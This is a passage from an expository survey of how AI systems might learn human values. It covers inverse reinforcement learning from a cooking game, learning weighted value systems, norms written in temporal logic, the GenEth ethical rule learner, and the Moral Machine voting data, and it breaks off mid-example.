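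Participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooking video game. Two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each scores 10 points for every onion soup they deliver within 60 seconds. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook can leave an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the halves, but this takes time away from making soup. Participants did not know that a computer program controlled the other cook. Whenever that cook walked past the bridge empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared as a call for help.

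Everyone played the first round on the left. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the variation within each group. Culture may not explain the whole gap. Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning also influenced how people played, and women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group.

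To learn a reward from the first round, the researchers cut the recordings into 2,958 short clips. Each clip starts when a player picks up an onion and ends when she drops it in her own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 clips, or 16%, ended at the bridge. They trained one agent on the Latino participants' clips and one on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained a third agent only on clips of sharing and a fourth only on clips of cooking.

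The reward function was a small neural network that took as input 18 numbers describing the situation, such as where the cook was standing relative to the stove, whether there was an onion on the bridge and whether the other cook had one. The learning method, called maximum entropy IRL, repeats two steps. It first trains an agent to collect as much of the current reward as it can, and counts how often the agent ends up in each situation. It then raises the reward for situations the human players reached more often than the agent, and lowers it for those they reached less often.

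This reward reflects altruism through two inputs, an onion on the bridge and an onion in the other cook's hands. Both had a higher value for the agent trained on Latino players. On the researchers' scale, onions in an agent's own pot had a value of 1 for both agents, while an onion in the other cook's hands had a value of 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained one.

### From onions to money

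A learned reward is more useful than a record of behaviour if it works in new situations. Oliveira and colleagues first tested the agents, without retraining them, in six new kitchens, some of which made sharing easier than cooking and some harder. In all six, the ratio of the average reward along a sharing route to the average reward along a cooking route was higher for the Latino-trained agent.

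The more ambitious test used money instead of onions. An agent starts with 5 units and a poorer neighbour with 2. At each of 100 steps, each must pay 1 or 2 units in expenses, and the agent decides whether to give its neighbour 1 unit. The agent receives an average of 10 units every eight steps, which just about covers its expenses, while the neighbour receives 2 and is nearly always running out.

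None of the 18 inputs involves money, so the researchers translated them by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", and "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". They kept the learned values of 1 and either 0.27 or 0.08, and added a penalty for running out of money. The Latino-trained agent donated more often, and both agents tended to give more when they were well off and the neighbour had little.

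This result follows almost directly from the translation. An agent that earns 0.27 points when its neighbour has money will give more than one that earns 0.08. The researchers did not ask their participants to play the donation game, so it is still unknown whether people who share more onions also give away more money. They list this as a test for future work, and cite an anthropologist's finding that Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when it was presented as a local gift-giving custom. In a University of Washington (2025) news release, Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggested that an AI company could use this approach to fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. However, the reward describes a group's average, and individuals varied so much that an assistant applying it to one Latino user would be relying on a stereotype.

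It is also unclear how much of what the agents learned was moral. Participants received $2 whatever their score, so some may have shared because they didn't care about winning. Others may have wanted the other player to like them. Someone who thought she ought to share might have failed to because she was busy learning the controls. Oliveira and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought was right, and acknowledge that they measured only behaviour. The moral content came from the researchers, who built a game with one obvious way to be kind and gave the network inputs for detecting it.

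### A reward function for each value

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) make the designer's choice of values explicit by requiring a list of value labels at the start. For each label, their method learns a value grounding, a rule for how far an action satisfies that value in a given setting. For each person, it learns a value system, meaning the weights she gives to the values. People share the groundings and differ only in their weights.

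They illustrate this with a driver who can go through the city centre or take the highway. The city route is quicker but burns more fuel in traffic. The table gives their scores for the two routes. It also includes their driver, who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, and a second driver, who cares three times as much.

| | City route | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −1.8 | −2.1 |
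| Sustainability | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| First driver: 2 × efficiency + sustainability | −5.6 | −5.4 |
| Second driver: 3 × efficiency + sustainability | −7.4 | −7.5 |

The first driver takes the highway and the second goes through the city. They agree about which route is quicker and which is greener, and both put efficiency first, but they still choose differently. The highway is 0.3 points worse for efficiency and 0.8 points better for sustainability, so a driver switches to the city route once her weight on efficiency is more than about 2.7 times (0.8/0.3) her weight on sustainability. From a single choice, an observer can learn only whether the ratio of her weights is above or below 2.7, and choices between other routes would narrow the range. The weights also depend on the units, so rescaling the efficiency scores would change the weight needed to describe the same driver.

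Shared groundings are a strong assumption. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. If two people disagreed about what fairness means, the method could mistake this for a disagreement about how much fairness matters.

Most real decisions unfold over many steps, so the method gives each value its own reward for each action in each state. A person's overall reward is the weighted sum:

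R(s, a) = w₁ × R₁(s, a) + w₂ × R₂(s, a) + …

Here s is the state, a is the action, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the first and second values, and w₁ and w₂ are the person's weights. The weights can't be negative, so the method can treat a person as indifferent to a value but not as opposed to it. The method scores a whole journey by adding up the rewards for its steps.

### Groundings first, then weights

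In the first stage, the method learns the groundings from experts, who compare two sequences of actions and judge which one better satisfies a single value, and by how much. Ordinary IRL would work poorly here because a grounding has to score every option. If people always choose option A over B and C, their behaviour does not show how B compares with C.

Each expert judgment is a number between 0 and 1, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. For efficiency, the city route's advantage of 0.3 gives exp(0.3)/(exp(0.3) + 1), or 0.57. This number measures how large the advantage is, whereas in the usual version of the model it would mean that 57% of choices favour the city route.

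The size of the gap matters because the second stage trades one value off against another. If the experts said only that the city route was more efficient, a grounding that put the gap at 0.1 would fit their judgment just as well. But a driver would then choose the city only if she weighted efficiency more than eight times as heavily as sustainability, so an observer who saw the second driver go through the city would conclude that she hardly cared about the environment.

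Few experts could say that one route beats another by exactly 0.57. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each sequence on a scale and converting the ratings with the same formula. But with whole-number ratings, the smallest difference they could express would convert to 0.73.

The second stage infers a person's weights from their actions. The method starts with arbitrary weights, computes how a noisily rational person with those weights would behave, and compares how often the simulated and real person take each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights and repeats. This is much easier than ordinary IRL because the groundings are fixed, leaving only two or three weights to find.

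It is easier partly because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people choose rationally by their named values and that other motives matter only to break ties. Some assumption about how people plan is needed because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how they plan. But this one leaves no room for a value that someone holds but fails to live up to, such as the speeding driver's belief about the school.

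### Simulated firefighters and simulated drivers

The first test is a simulated fire in a high-rise building, with 1,200 states and seven actions, including evacuating the occupants, containing the fire and preparing equipment. Actions are scored on two values. "Professionalism" means following good firefighting practice, and "proximity" means saving as many lives as possible, even in dangerous conditions. Evacuating people from a fierce fire without knowing the state of the building scores well on proximity but can score badly on professionalism, because it puts the firefighter's life at risk.

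Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues created six firefighters with different weights, from all proximity to all professionalism. The method first learned the groundings from 10,000 comparisons. The researchers then combined the learned groundings using various weights and tested them on 1,000 random pairs of action sequences. The results matched those from the true groundings at least 98.7% of the time. The method then recovered all six firefighters' weights to within 0.002.

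The second test uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 segments. Its values are sustainability (measured by fuel use), efficiency (travel time) and comfort (higher on slower roads). The method learned these groundings almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the neural network's three inputs were the fuel use, travel time and discomfort of each segment.

The weights were harder to recover. One of the ten simulated drivers gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The method estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. It predicted her best routes perfectly but wrongly inferred that she cared a little about the environment. Faster roads in this network also use less fuel, so sustainability and efficiency usually favour the same road, and different weights can produce identical driving. The mistake would start to matter if she bought a car that used little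 energy in slow traffic, because an assistant with the wrong weights might then send her on slower routes to save energy.

No people took part in either test. The firefighters and drivers were computer programs that had exactly the values on the list and fit the learner's assumptions. The researchers calculated the "expert" comparisons from the true rewards. They also gave the second stage each program's complete policy, whereas a real observer would see only a sample of behaviour. The near-perfect scores are evidence that the algorithm can solve the problem as posed, not that people's values take this form. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they still need to test the method on sequences of real decisions.

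Several of the labels are also not moral in any ordinary sense; comfort, for example, is usually a matter of taste. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define values broadly, as abstract concepts that guide behaviour, and the algorithm works the same way whether the label is "comfort" or "justice". Whoever writes the list decides which values count as moral. If they leave out something that matters to people, such as avoiding fines, the method will attribute its effects to the values on the list.

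### Train travellers with different priorities

An earlier study by largely the same team, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), did use data from people. The researchers analysed a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two possible journeys. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

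The algorithm is meant to describe a society without averaging everyone together or giving each person a separate value system. It sorts people into groups whose members share the same weights. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best match her choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats. It also favours solutions in which the groups differ from one another, and occasionally makes random changes to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. All the groups use the same groundings, and the algorithm prioritises fitting these over fitting people's choices.

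The model matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices with a single value system and 84.5% with three. About 262 travellers were in a group that cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 in one that cared mostly about time, and 38 in one that cared mostly about cost. People on business trips made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of all travellers, and shoppers were about twice as common in the cost group as overall. The algorithm had no information about trip purpose, so these patterns suggest that the groups are real. They also suggest that the weights may partly describe the trip rather than the traveller's values. The same person may put time first when her employer is paying and cost first when she is paying, without any change in her values.

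Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues counted a journey as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter time between trains, rather than asking travellers which journeys they found comfortable. In the 28% of cases where these two features favoured different journeys, the model could learn either ranking. The single value system put nearly all its weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that it made use of this freedom. "Comfort" may therefore have come to mean partly whatever helped to predict people's choices, and a loosely defined moral label such as "fairness" could come to include unrelated motives in the same way.

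The team also trained a model that had no named values and treated all the travellers as one person. It matched 96.4% of choices, compared with 84.5% for three value systems. Some of that advantage may come from overfitting, but the researchers conclude that people's choices are too complex to explain with weights on a few simple values. They accept lower accuracy to get a model that people can understand. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the grouping method to sequences of decisions, but tests it only in artificial environments.

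### Norms that depend on the past

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that IRL is the wrong kind of tool for learning morality. People judge actions partly by the intentions and reasons behind them, by the norms that apply, and by what the person would have done in other circumstances. One person might call a nurse for someone in pain while another holds the sufferer's hand, and an observer who looks only at behaviour sees two different actions, although both follow the same norm. An agent that learned the right action for every situation would still not have learned why it was right, so it could not explain itself or adjust sensibly after a mistake.

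They also give a mathematical argument, using the example of a nurse who must alternate between patients in two rooms joined by a corridor. When she is in the corridor, the right direction depends on which room she has just left. IRL usually looks for a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For any such reward, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. If the state records only that the nurse is in the corridor, that policy will always send her to the same room, and she will be wrong half the time. Choosing at random does no better on average.

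Everyday norms often have this structure. For example, whether you have to pay rent today depends on whether you have already paid it this month (Kasenberg, 2017, a blog post in *AI Ethics*).

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a more serious case, in which a robot should care for a patient only while it has her consent. At each step she had a 10% chance of giving consent and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. In between she gave no signal, so the robot had to remember the last one. The robot learned from 30 demonstrations of correct behaviour using a standard IRL algorithm, then acted on its own. In each of 500 trials, it gave care without consent or withheld care the patient wanted on between 30% and 70% of steps.

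Kasenberg and colleagues agree that adding the patient's last signal to the state would solve the problem, but reply that designers would need to know the norm already to know which fact to add. Recording the agent's whole history would cover every possible norm, but no state would ever occur twice, so the agent could not learn from repeated experience. A system could also learn what to remember while running, which they regard as a departure from ordinary IRL. Their argument is strongest for a general-purpose assistant and weaker for a care robot, whose designer would surely think of consent.

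The cooking game is evidence that the problem affects real data. In the second round, participants moved to the disadvantaged side of the kitchen, and a random half of them had a partner who shared onions. When participants returned to the easy side for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first round, while the others shared about as many as before. The first group may have changed because many people think they should repay kindness. But none of the reward function's 18 inputs records what happened in earlier rounds, so the function could not represent such a norm.

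### When breaking a norm is just another cost

Arnold and colleagues also describe a simulated shop. An agent has $50 and can buy a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to it, or walk out without paying. If the shop catches it stealing, it loses 100 points. Buying brings a net gain of 30, while stealing brings an expected gain of 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught. If that chance is below 30%, stealing has the higher expected gain, and a system that learns from such agents will learn to steal.

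As Arnold and colleagues say, bad examples are a problem for any system that learns by observation. But the shop also illustrates how Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues deal with norms, which their method includes only through their effects, such as the chance that someone will notice a violation and punish it. With efficiency and comfort as its only values, the method could not distinguish someone who pays because stealing is wrong from someone who pays because of the cameras.

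If honesty were added to the list, stealing would lower the score even when nobody was watching, and a designer could read the weight on honesty and correct it. A designer could also use the learned weights to work out some of what people would have done in other circumstances. For example, the second driver would take the highway if its efficiency score rose from −2.1 to −2.0.

But a weighted sum allows any value to be outweighed. Suppose an agent loses 50 points for dishonesty when it steals, and the shop never catches anyone. If the trinket is worth $60 and costs $30, the agent will buy it, because buying brings 30 points and stealing only 10. If the trinket is worth $600 and costs $300, buying brings 300 points and stealing 550, so the agent steals it. Some people think this way, but others would say that stealing for gain is wrong however large the gain, and no fixed weight on honesty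 can rule out stealing for every possible prize.

Separate reward functions do not solve the problem of history either. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first define a grounding broadly enough to score a whole sequence of actions, so it could take a kept promise into account. They then assume that the score is a sum of rewards for individual steps, so the method can account for the promise only if the state records that someone made it. The score also leaves out intentions, so a firefighter who evacuates people to save them receives the same score as one who does it to impress a reporter.

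### Stating the norms explicitly

Arnold and colleagues propose combining rewards with norms written in a logical language. The agent collects as much reward as it can within the limits set by the norms. In their example, an agent on a small grid can reach either of two goals. A norm forbids the closer one, so the agent goes to the other, even if the closer one offers more reward. They expect difficulties because norms can conflict, as when firefighters need water during a drought, and because people can satisfy a norm such as kindness to different degrees.

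Kasenberg and colleagues describe a way to infer norms from behaviour, so that people don't have to write every norm by hand. Their method uses temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Temporal logic can express the consent rule, including what the robot has to remember. At all times, once the patient consents, the robot must give care until she withdraws her consent, and once she withdraws it, the robot must give none until she consents again.

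Their algorithm searches for short rules that the observed behaviour follows much better than random behaviour would. It measures how badly someone breaks a rule by counting the fewest moments that would have to be deleted from the record for the rest to comply, with later moments counting for less. If a carer got two steps out of ten wrong, her score would be about 2, while someone acting at random might score about 5. The comparison with random behaviour eliminates empty rules that nobody can break, such as "always either give care or don't".

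This approach is less well tested than the criticism of IRL. Kasenberg and colleagues did not report that their algorithm had found the consent rule, and they expected the search to take a long time. They did test it on agents that followed random rewards on a 4 × 4 grid, and the rules it inferred often led to nearly as much reward as the original behaviour. The algorithm also needs someone to supply its basic terms, such as "consent given", just as the method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues needs a list of values.

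The two approaches can be combined. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system in which designers express norms in temporal logic and a form of IRL uses people's behaviour to estimate how important each norm is. This resembles learning weights for named values, except that the norms can refer to the past.

Language models can now infer some norms without a formal search. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether they can work out the hidden rules of a simulated environment by interacting with other agents. In one check, the researchers took eight norms that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as always leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model did as well as before on most of the norms but worse on two that banned using a particular door. In one of these cases,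 it took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban on the door.

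## Learning ethical principles from experts' cases

An observer who sees someone break a norm can't tell whether that person rejects the norm, forgot it or gave in to temptation. Asking people for moral verdicts avoids this problem. In *GenEth* (2018), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argue that ethical principles drawn from a consensus of ethicists should guide how autonomous systems behave. Their program, GenEth, takes ethicists' verdicts on particular dilemmas and finds a general rule that fits them. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes two earlier, narrower systems: MedEthEx, which advised on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminded elderly patients to take their medication.

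### Duties that can be outweighed

GenEth builds on a moral theory that W. D. Ross published in 1930. Ross thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that no single principle lies behind them all. He called these prima facie duties, which Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, define as duties that bind unless another duty overrides them. For example, a nurse has a duty to respect a patient's wishes and a duty to protect him from harm, and the second may outweigh the first when he refuses a drug he badly needs. Defenders of the theory gave no formula for settling such conflicts, because they thought people could see which duty should take priority in a particular case. The Andersons use these judgments as data to look for a formula.

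An ethicist describes each case to GenEth by its morally relevant features, such as harm or benefit. Each feature comes with a duty to minimise or maximise it. An action scores 1 if it satisfies the duty, −1 if it violates it and 0 if the duty isn't involved, though the scale can widen. GenEth then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's.

Suppose a patient refuses his medication and will come to harm without it, and a robot can either notify the person in charge of his care or keep quiet. Notifying scores 1 for minimising harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and 1. If the ethicist judges that notifying is better, subtracting the scores for keeping quiet from those for notifying turns the case into (1 − (−1), −1 − 1), or (2, −2).

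GenEth learns a rule with one or more clauses, each of which sets minimum differences between two actions. One action is preferable to the other if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause. If each action passes this test against the other, they tie.

### From four cases to a rule

GenEth finds the clauses using inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative ones. The ethicist's verdicts are the positive examples. GenEth creates the negative ones by swapping the two actions, so (2, −2) gives (−2, 2). It starts with minimums so low that the rule covers everything, then raises them until the rule excludes every negative example. If this also excludes any positive examples, GenEth adds clauses until together they cover every positive example.

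*GENETH*, an earlier paper by the Andersons, works through four cases involving a medication-reminder robot. Its table gives the better action's score minus the worse action's. The paper treats interaction as irrelevant in the first three cases, where the patient answers the robot.

| Case | Better action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patient refuses a drug and will come to harm without it | Notify | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
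| 2. Patient doesn't want a drug that would make him a little more comfortable | Don't notify | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Patient doesn't want a drug that would clear up debilitating symptoms | Notify | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 4. As in case 2, but the patient doesn't respond at all | Notify | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The ethicist first enters case 1 with harm as its only feature. The difference is 2 and its reverse is −2. The starting rule accepts both because it allows any difference of −2 or more, so GenEth raises the minimum to −1 to exclude the reverse.

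In case 2 the better action provides less benefit, and GenEth suggests a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this. With a duty to maximise benefit instead, the better action does worse on the only duty involved, which GenEth does not allow, so it prompts the ethicist for another feature. She adds respect for autonomy and goes back to score it in case 1 as well. A single clause can no longer work, because minimums low enough to cover both verdicts would also cover the reverse of case 2. GenEth therefore learns two:

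harm ≥ 1, or
(harm ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1)

Case 3 at first has the same scores as case 2 but the opposite verdict. GenEth treats this as a contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, add a feature or widen a scale. She widens the scale for benefit so that it runs from −2 to 2, which doubles the difference in case 3. Case 4 also contradicts case 2, and this time she adds a feature, interaction, because silence is different from refusal. The final rule is:

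harm ≥ 1, or
interaction ≥ 1, or
benefit ≥ 3, or
(harm ≥ −1 and benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1 and interaction ≥ −1)

In these situations the robot should notify someone if the patient would come to harm, does not respond or would lose a large benefit. Otherwise it should respect his refusal.

Anyone who questions one of GenEth's decisions can look up the clause behind it and the cases behind that clause. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how GenEth explains a choice by comparing the two options on each feature and then citing the principle. Bruce McLaren's earlier system (2003) retrieved past cases and principles relevant to a new dilemma in engineering ethics but made no judgments. Marcello Guarini's 2006 neural network classified acts of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable, but it had no clauses to inspect.

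The Andersons also prefer rules to weighted sums, because they proved in 2006 that fixed weights on duties cannot capture every way in which duties interact. The four medication cases don't require rules, since weights of 4 for harm, 3 for autonomy and 2 each for benefit and interaction reproduce all the verdicts. But the two approaches can give different verdicts in new cases. Under the harm clause, notifying remains preferable however much autonomy the patient loses, whereas under a weighted sum, a large enough loss of autonomy would make keeping quiet preferable.

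### Cases that nobody entered

In all four cases, whatever one action satisfies, the other violates to the same degree, so every difference is an even number. Without this symmetry, the final rule gives strange results. Suppose one action causes harm (−1) and another has no effect on harm (0), with nothing else at stake. The harmless action is better by 1, which satisfies the harm clause. But the harmful one is worse by only 1, which satisfies the last clause, so the two actions tie. An action that prevents harm (1) would tie with the harmless one but beat the harmful one. No ranking fits these three results, which is a problem because the Andersons want robots to sort their options with such rules.

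They recognise the problem in a simpler example with one duty, where treating ties as negative examples solves it. They also call GenEth's verdicts on new cases provisional and hope to handle asymmetrical actions in future work.

A rule learned from few cases can also be too broad. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, a conference paper with the same title as the 2018 article, consider when a car should take control from its driver. In two of their six cases, the car should take over from a driver who is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason, but not from one who is speeding to a hospital. One clause of the resulting rule favours taking over if this improves compliance with the limit by at least 1 and worsens imminent harm by no more than 1. Under this rule, the car would probably take over from the driver who does 45 past the school. But it would also take over from someone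 doing 35 on an empty road with a limit of 30, if the ethicist scored mild speeding as 1 degree of violation. Taking over improved compliance by 4 in the extreme speeding case, but GenEth raised the minimum improvement only as far as needed to exclude the negative examples. The Andersons say that more cases would probably refine the rule.

### An ethical Turing test

To evaluate the rules, the Andersons gave ethicists a multiple-choice test and compared their answers with GenEth's. They call this an ethical Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposed test of whether a machine is intelligent. The 28 questions covered medication reminders, search and rescue, assisted driving, and whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Five ethicists took the test, including the one working on the project. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's, and on every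 question a majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth.

These figures make the rules look better than they are. About 60% of the questions came from the cases that GenEth had learned from. Answers to those questions show whether other ethicists share the original verdicts, but not whether the rules extend to new cases. The project's own ethicist also agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions. Without that ethicist's answers, the agreement rate falls to 85% (95 out of 112), and the other ethicists' individual rates range from 75% to 89%.

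The Andersons take the majority on every question as evidence of a consensus. But the 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so six questions had exactly two. On those six, the four outside ethicists split evenly, and the majority depended on the project's own ethicist. This matters because Anderson and Anderson say in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015) that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus. They note that the most contested questions were about reconsidering treatment, which they think people are less likely to leave to a machine.

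GenEth's developers also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to bring out the relevant features. It might, but the new wording would encourage ethicists to think in GenEth's terms, whether or not those terms are the right ones.

### Choosing the experts

GenEth needs no method for separating moral values from tastes or habits, because it collects only moral verdicts. But someone must decide whose verdicts to use. The Andersons choose ethicists because they believe that long and careful thought about ethics produces expertise. Hooker and Kim (2018) doubt this in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions, and argue that professionals' intuitions are no more reliable. Their evidence about professionals is indirect because, as they acknowledge, it concerns whether ethicists live by their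 beliefs, not how good their intuitions are.

Hooker and Kim would derive rules from logical consistency instead. For example, stealing a watch because it is easy fails their test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did the same. A system built this way would not rely on experts, but it would not learn anyone's values. Another option is to ask the public, as the Moral Machine project did. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts that project with GenEth.

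The larger problem for operator value learning is that ethicists are usually not the operators. The patient's own values affect the medication rule mainly through the autonomy score. If one patient refuses a sedative because he thinks it wrong to dull his mind and another refuses because he dislikes the taste, both get the same score unless the ethicist adds a feature to distinguish them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues similarly object that the learned principles may not match people's actual values, and that the method assumes one set of preferences for everyone affected.

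Hooker and Kim also question the Andersons' policy for cases on which experts disagree, because a machine that makes no choice still affects the outcome. For example, if the medication robot's designers forbid it to decide, it will not notify anyone, which is one of the two actions in dispute.

### Choosing the duties and scales

The list of duties is also open to dispute. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine might have only one, to bring about a good enough level of expected welfare. The Andersons' list for an eldercare robot is much longer and includes maintaining its own readiness, which can mean charging its batteries. Many people wouldn't consider that a moral duty, but the robot uses the rule to weigh it alongside preventing harm.

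Hooker and Kim object to the scales with the example of a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain 1 point, they argue, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 to prevent this, although −2 would be enough with one shareholder. This is a serious problem for a system that adds up scores, but GenEth doesn't have to add them. An ethicist could enter the case, widen the autonomy scale and get a benefit clause that applies only when the loss of autonomy is below a fixed limit, however many shareholders there are. The medication rule has no such limit, so until someone enters a case like this, a large enough benefit will override any loss of autonomy.

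Even with a finished rule, a robot needs scores for its current situation. In the Andersons' prototype, which ran on Nao, a small humanoid robot, an overseer entered when each drug was due, how much harm missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The program used this information to update the scores over time. If the overseer underestimated the harm, a robot with a perfect rule would still act badly. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes later versions in a simulated and a real robot.

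### Features that nobody listed

The driving rule has no feature for a school, so speeding past schoolchildren gets the same scores as speeding past a field, unless the ethicist counts the children as being in imminent danger. Attempts to learn who should get a kidney have the same problem with unlisted features.

The Andersons reply that the list can grow. If an ethicist enters both cases and judges that the car should take over only at the school, GenEth detects a contradiction and prompts her for whatever distinguishes them. It also requests cases that its rule doesn't yet cover, such as ones involving an unused duty or a new combination of duties. This is how interaction entered the medication rule. The ability to grow is an advantage over a fixed list of values, and other researchers have used the same learning technique similarly. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring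 and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes a customer service program that starts with a code of ethics and learns further rules when the code doesn't settle a case.

But GenEth can request new cases only in terms of the duties it already has. If an ethicist has entered only cases about motorways, it cannot suggest one involving a school. If she never thinks of such a case herself, no contradiction arises and the rule appears complete.

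Language models can now supply some of the missing cases. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026) used one to extract candidate dilemmas from four classical works. A logic solver then checked that a person in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of the 185 candidates passed. This method could show an ethicist conflicts she had not considered. The solver does not determine which duty should take priority, so a system like GenEth would still need her verdict.

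## Learning from millions of votes: the Moral Machine

Unlike GenEth, whose rules came from a few ethicists, the Moral Machine put moral dilemmas to anyone who visited its website. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched the site in June 2016, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that by December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions on it.

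Each dilemma shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The user answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. Each group usually has one to five members, drawn from twenty types of character, including a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

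A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them focus on six factors, with two dilemmas for each: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other is completely random. In every dilemma, the site also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the groups are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones.

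### Measuring the effect of one factor

Awad and colleagues measured how much each factor matters by comparing two probabilities. For age, the calculation is:

effect of age = P(users spare a group, given that it is the younger one) − P(users spare a group, given that it is the older one)

The result was 0.49. Every age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, so users spared the younger group about 75% of the time. Random assignment makes the younger group as likely as the older one to be in the car or to be crossing on a red light, so these differences average out. The site showed dilemmas without traffic lights more often than others, so the researchers reweighted the data.

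The largest effects favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users had weaker preferences for legal crossers over jaywalkers, executives over homeless people, athletes over overweight people, and women over men. The smallest effect was a preference for letting the car stay on course, at 0.06, which corresponds to a split of 53% to 47%.

The effect sizes partly reflect the site's design. Awad and colleagues expected that adding dilemmas between two similar groups, such as men against men, would roughly halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species, and leave the effect of numbers unchanged. An average effect also doesn't show how people differ. An effect of 0.49 could mean that everyone spares the young three times out of four, or that three quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the old.

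The researchers described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 users by its nine effects, then repeatedly merged the most similar countries, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one, and the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. In countries with more economic inequality, users favoured executives over homeless people more strongly.

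### Building an electorate out of models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the data to make decisions as well as to describe people. They took 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million users and fitted a separate model to each user. The model describes an outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls are in the group and whether they are passengers, and gives each user a weight for each number. The chance that she chooses outcome X over outcome Z is:

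P(X chosen over Z) = Φ(weighted sum for X − weighted sum for Z)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. The formula closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model. Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged all 1.3 million sets of weights into one. When a car faces a dilemma, it scores each option with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. They averaged the weights in advance because a car about to crash has no time to evaluate a million models.

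Noothigattu and colleagues proved that if an electorate behaves like their averaged model, the option with the highest score in the model wins, or at least ties, under most common voting rules. These include plurality voting, which picks the option with the most first places, and the Borda count, which gives points for every place in a ranking, so an option that many people rank second can win. In such an electorate, if option A has a higher score than option B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged, a property they call swap-dominance. This guarantees the result for any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking.

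The theorem applies only after the averaging. It gives no guarantee that different rules would agree if the 1.3 million people voted themselves.

### Three voters

Suppose a car must hit either a child crossing on red or an adult crossing on green. Ann and Ben care mostly about saving the young. Carla thinks age should not matter and people who obey the signal should be safe.

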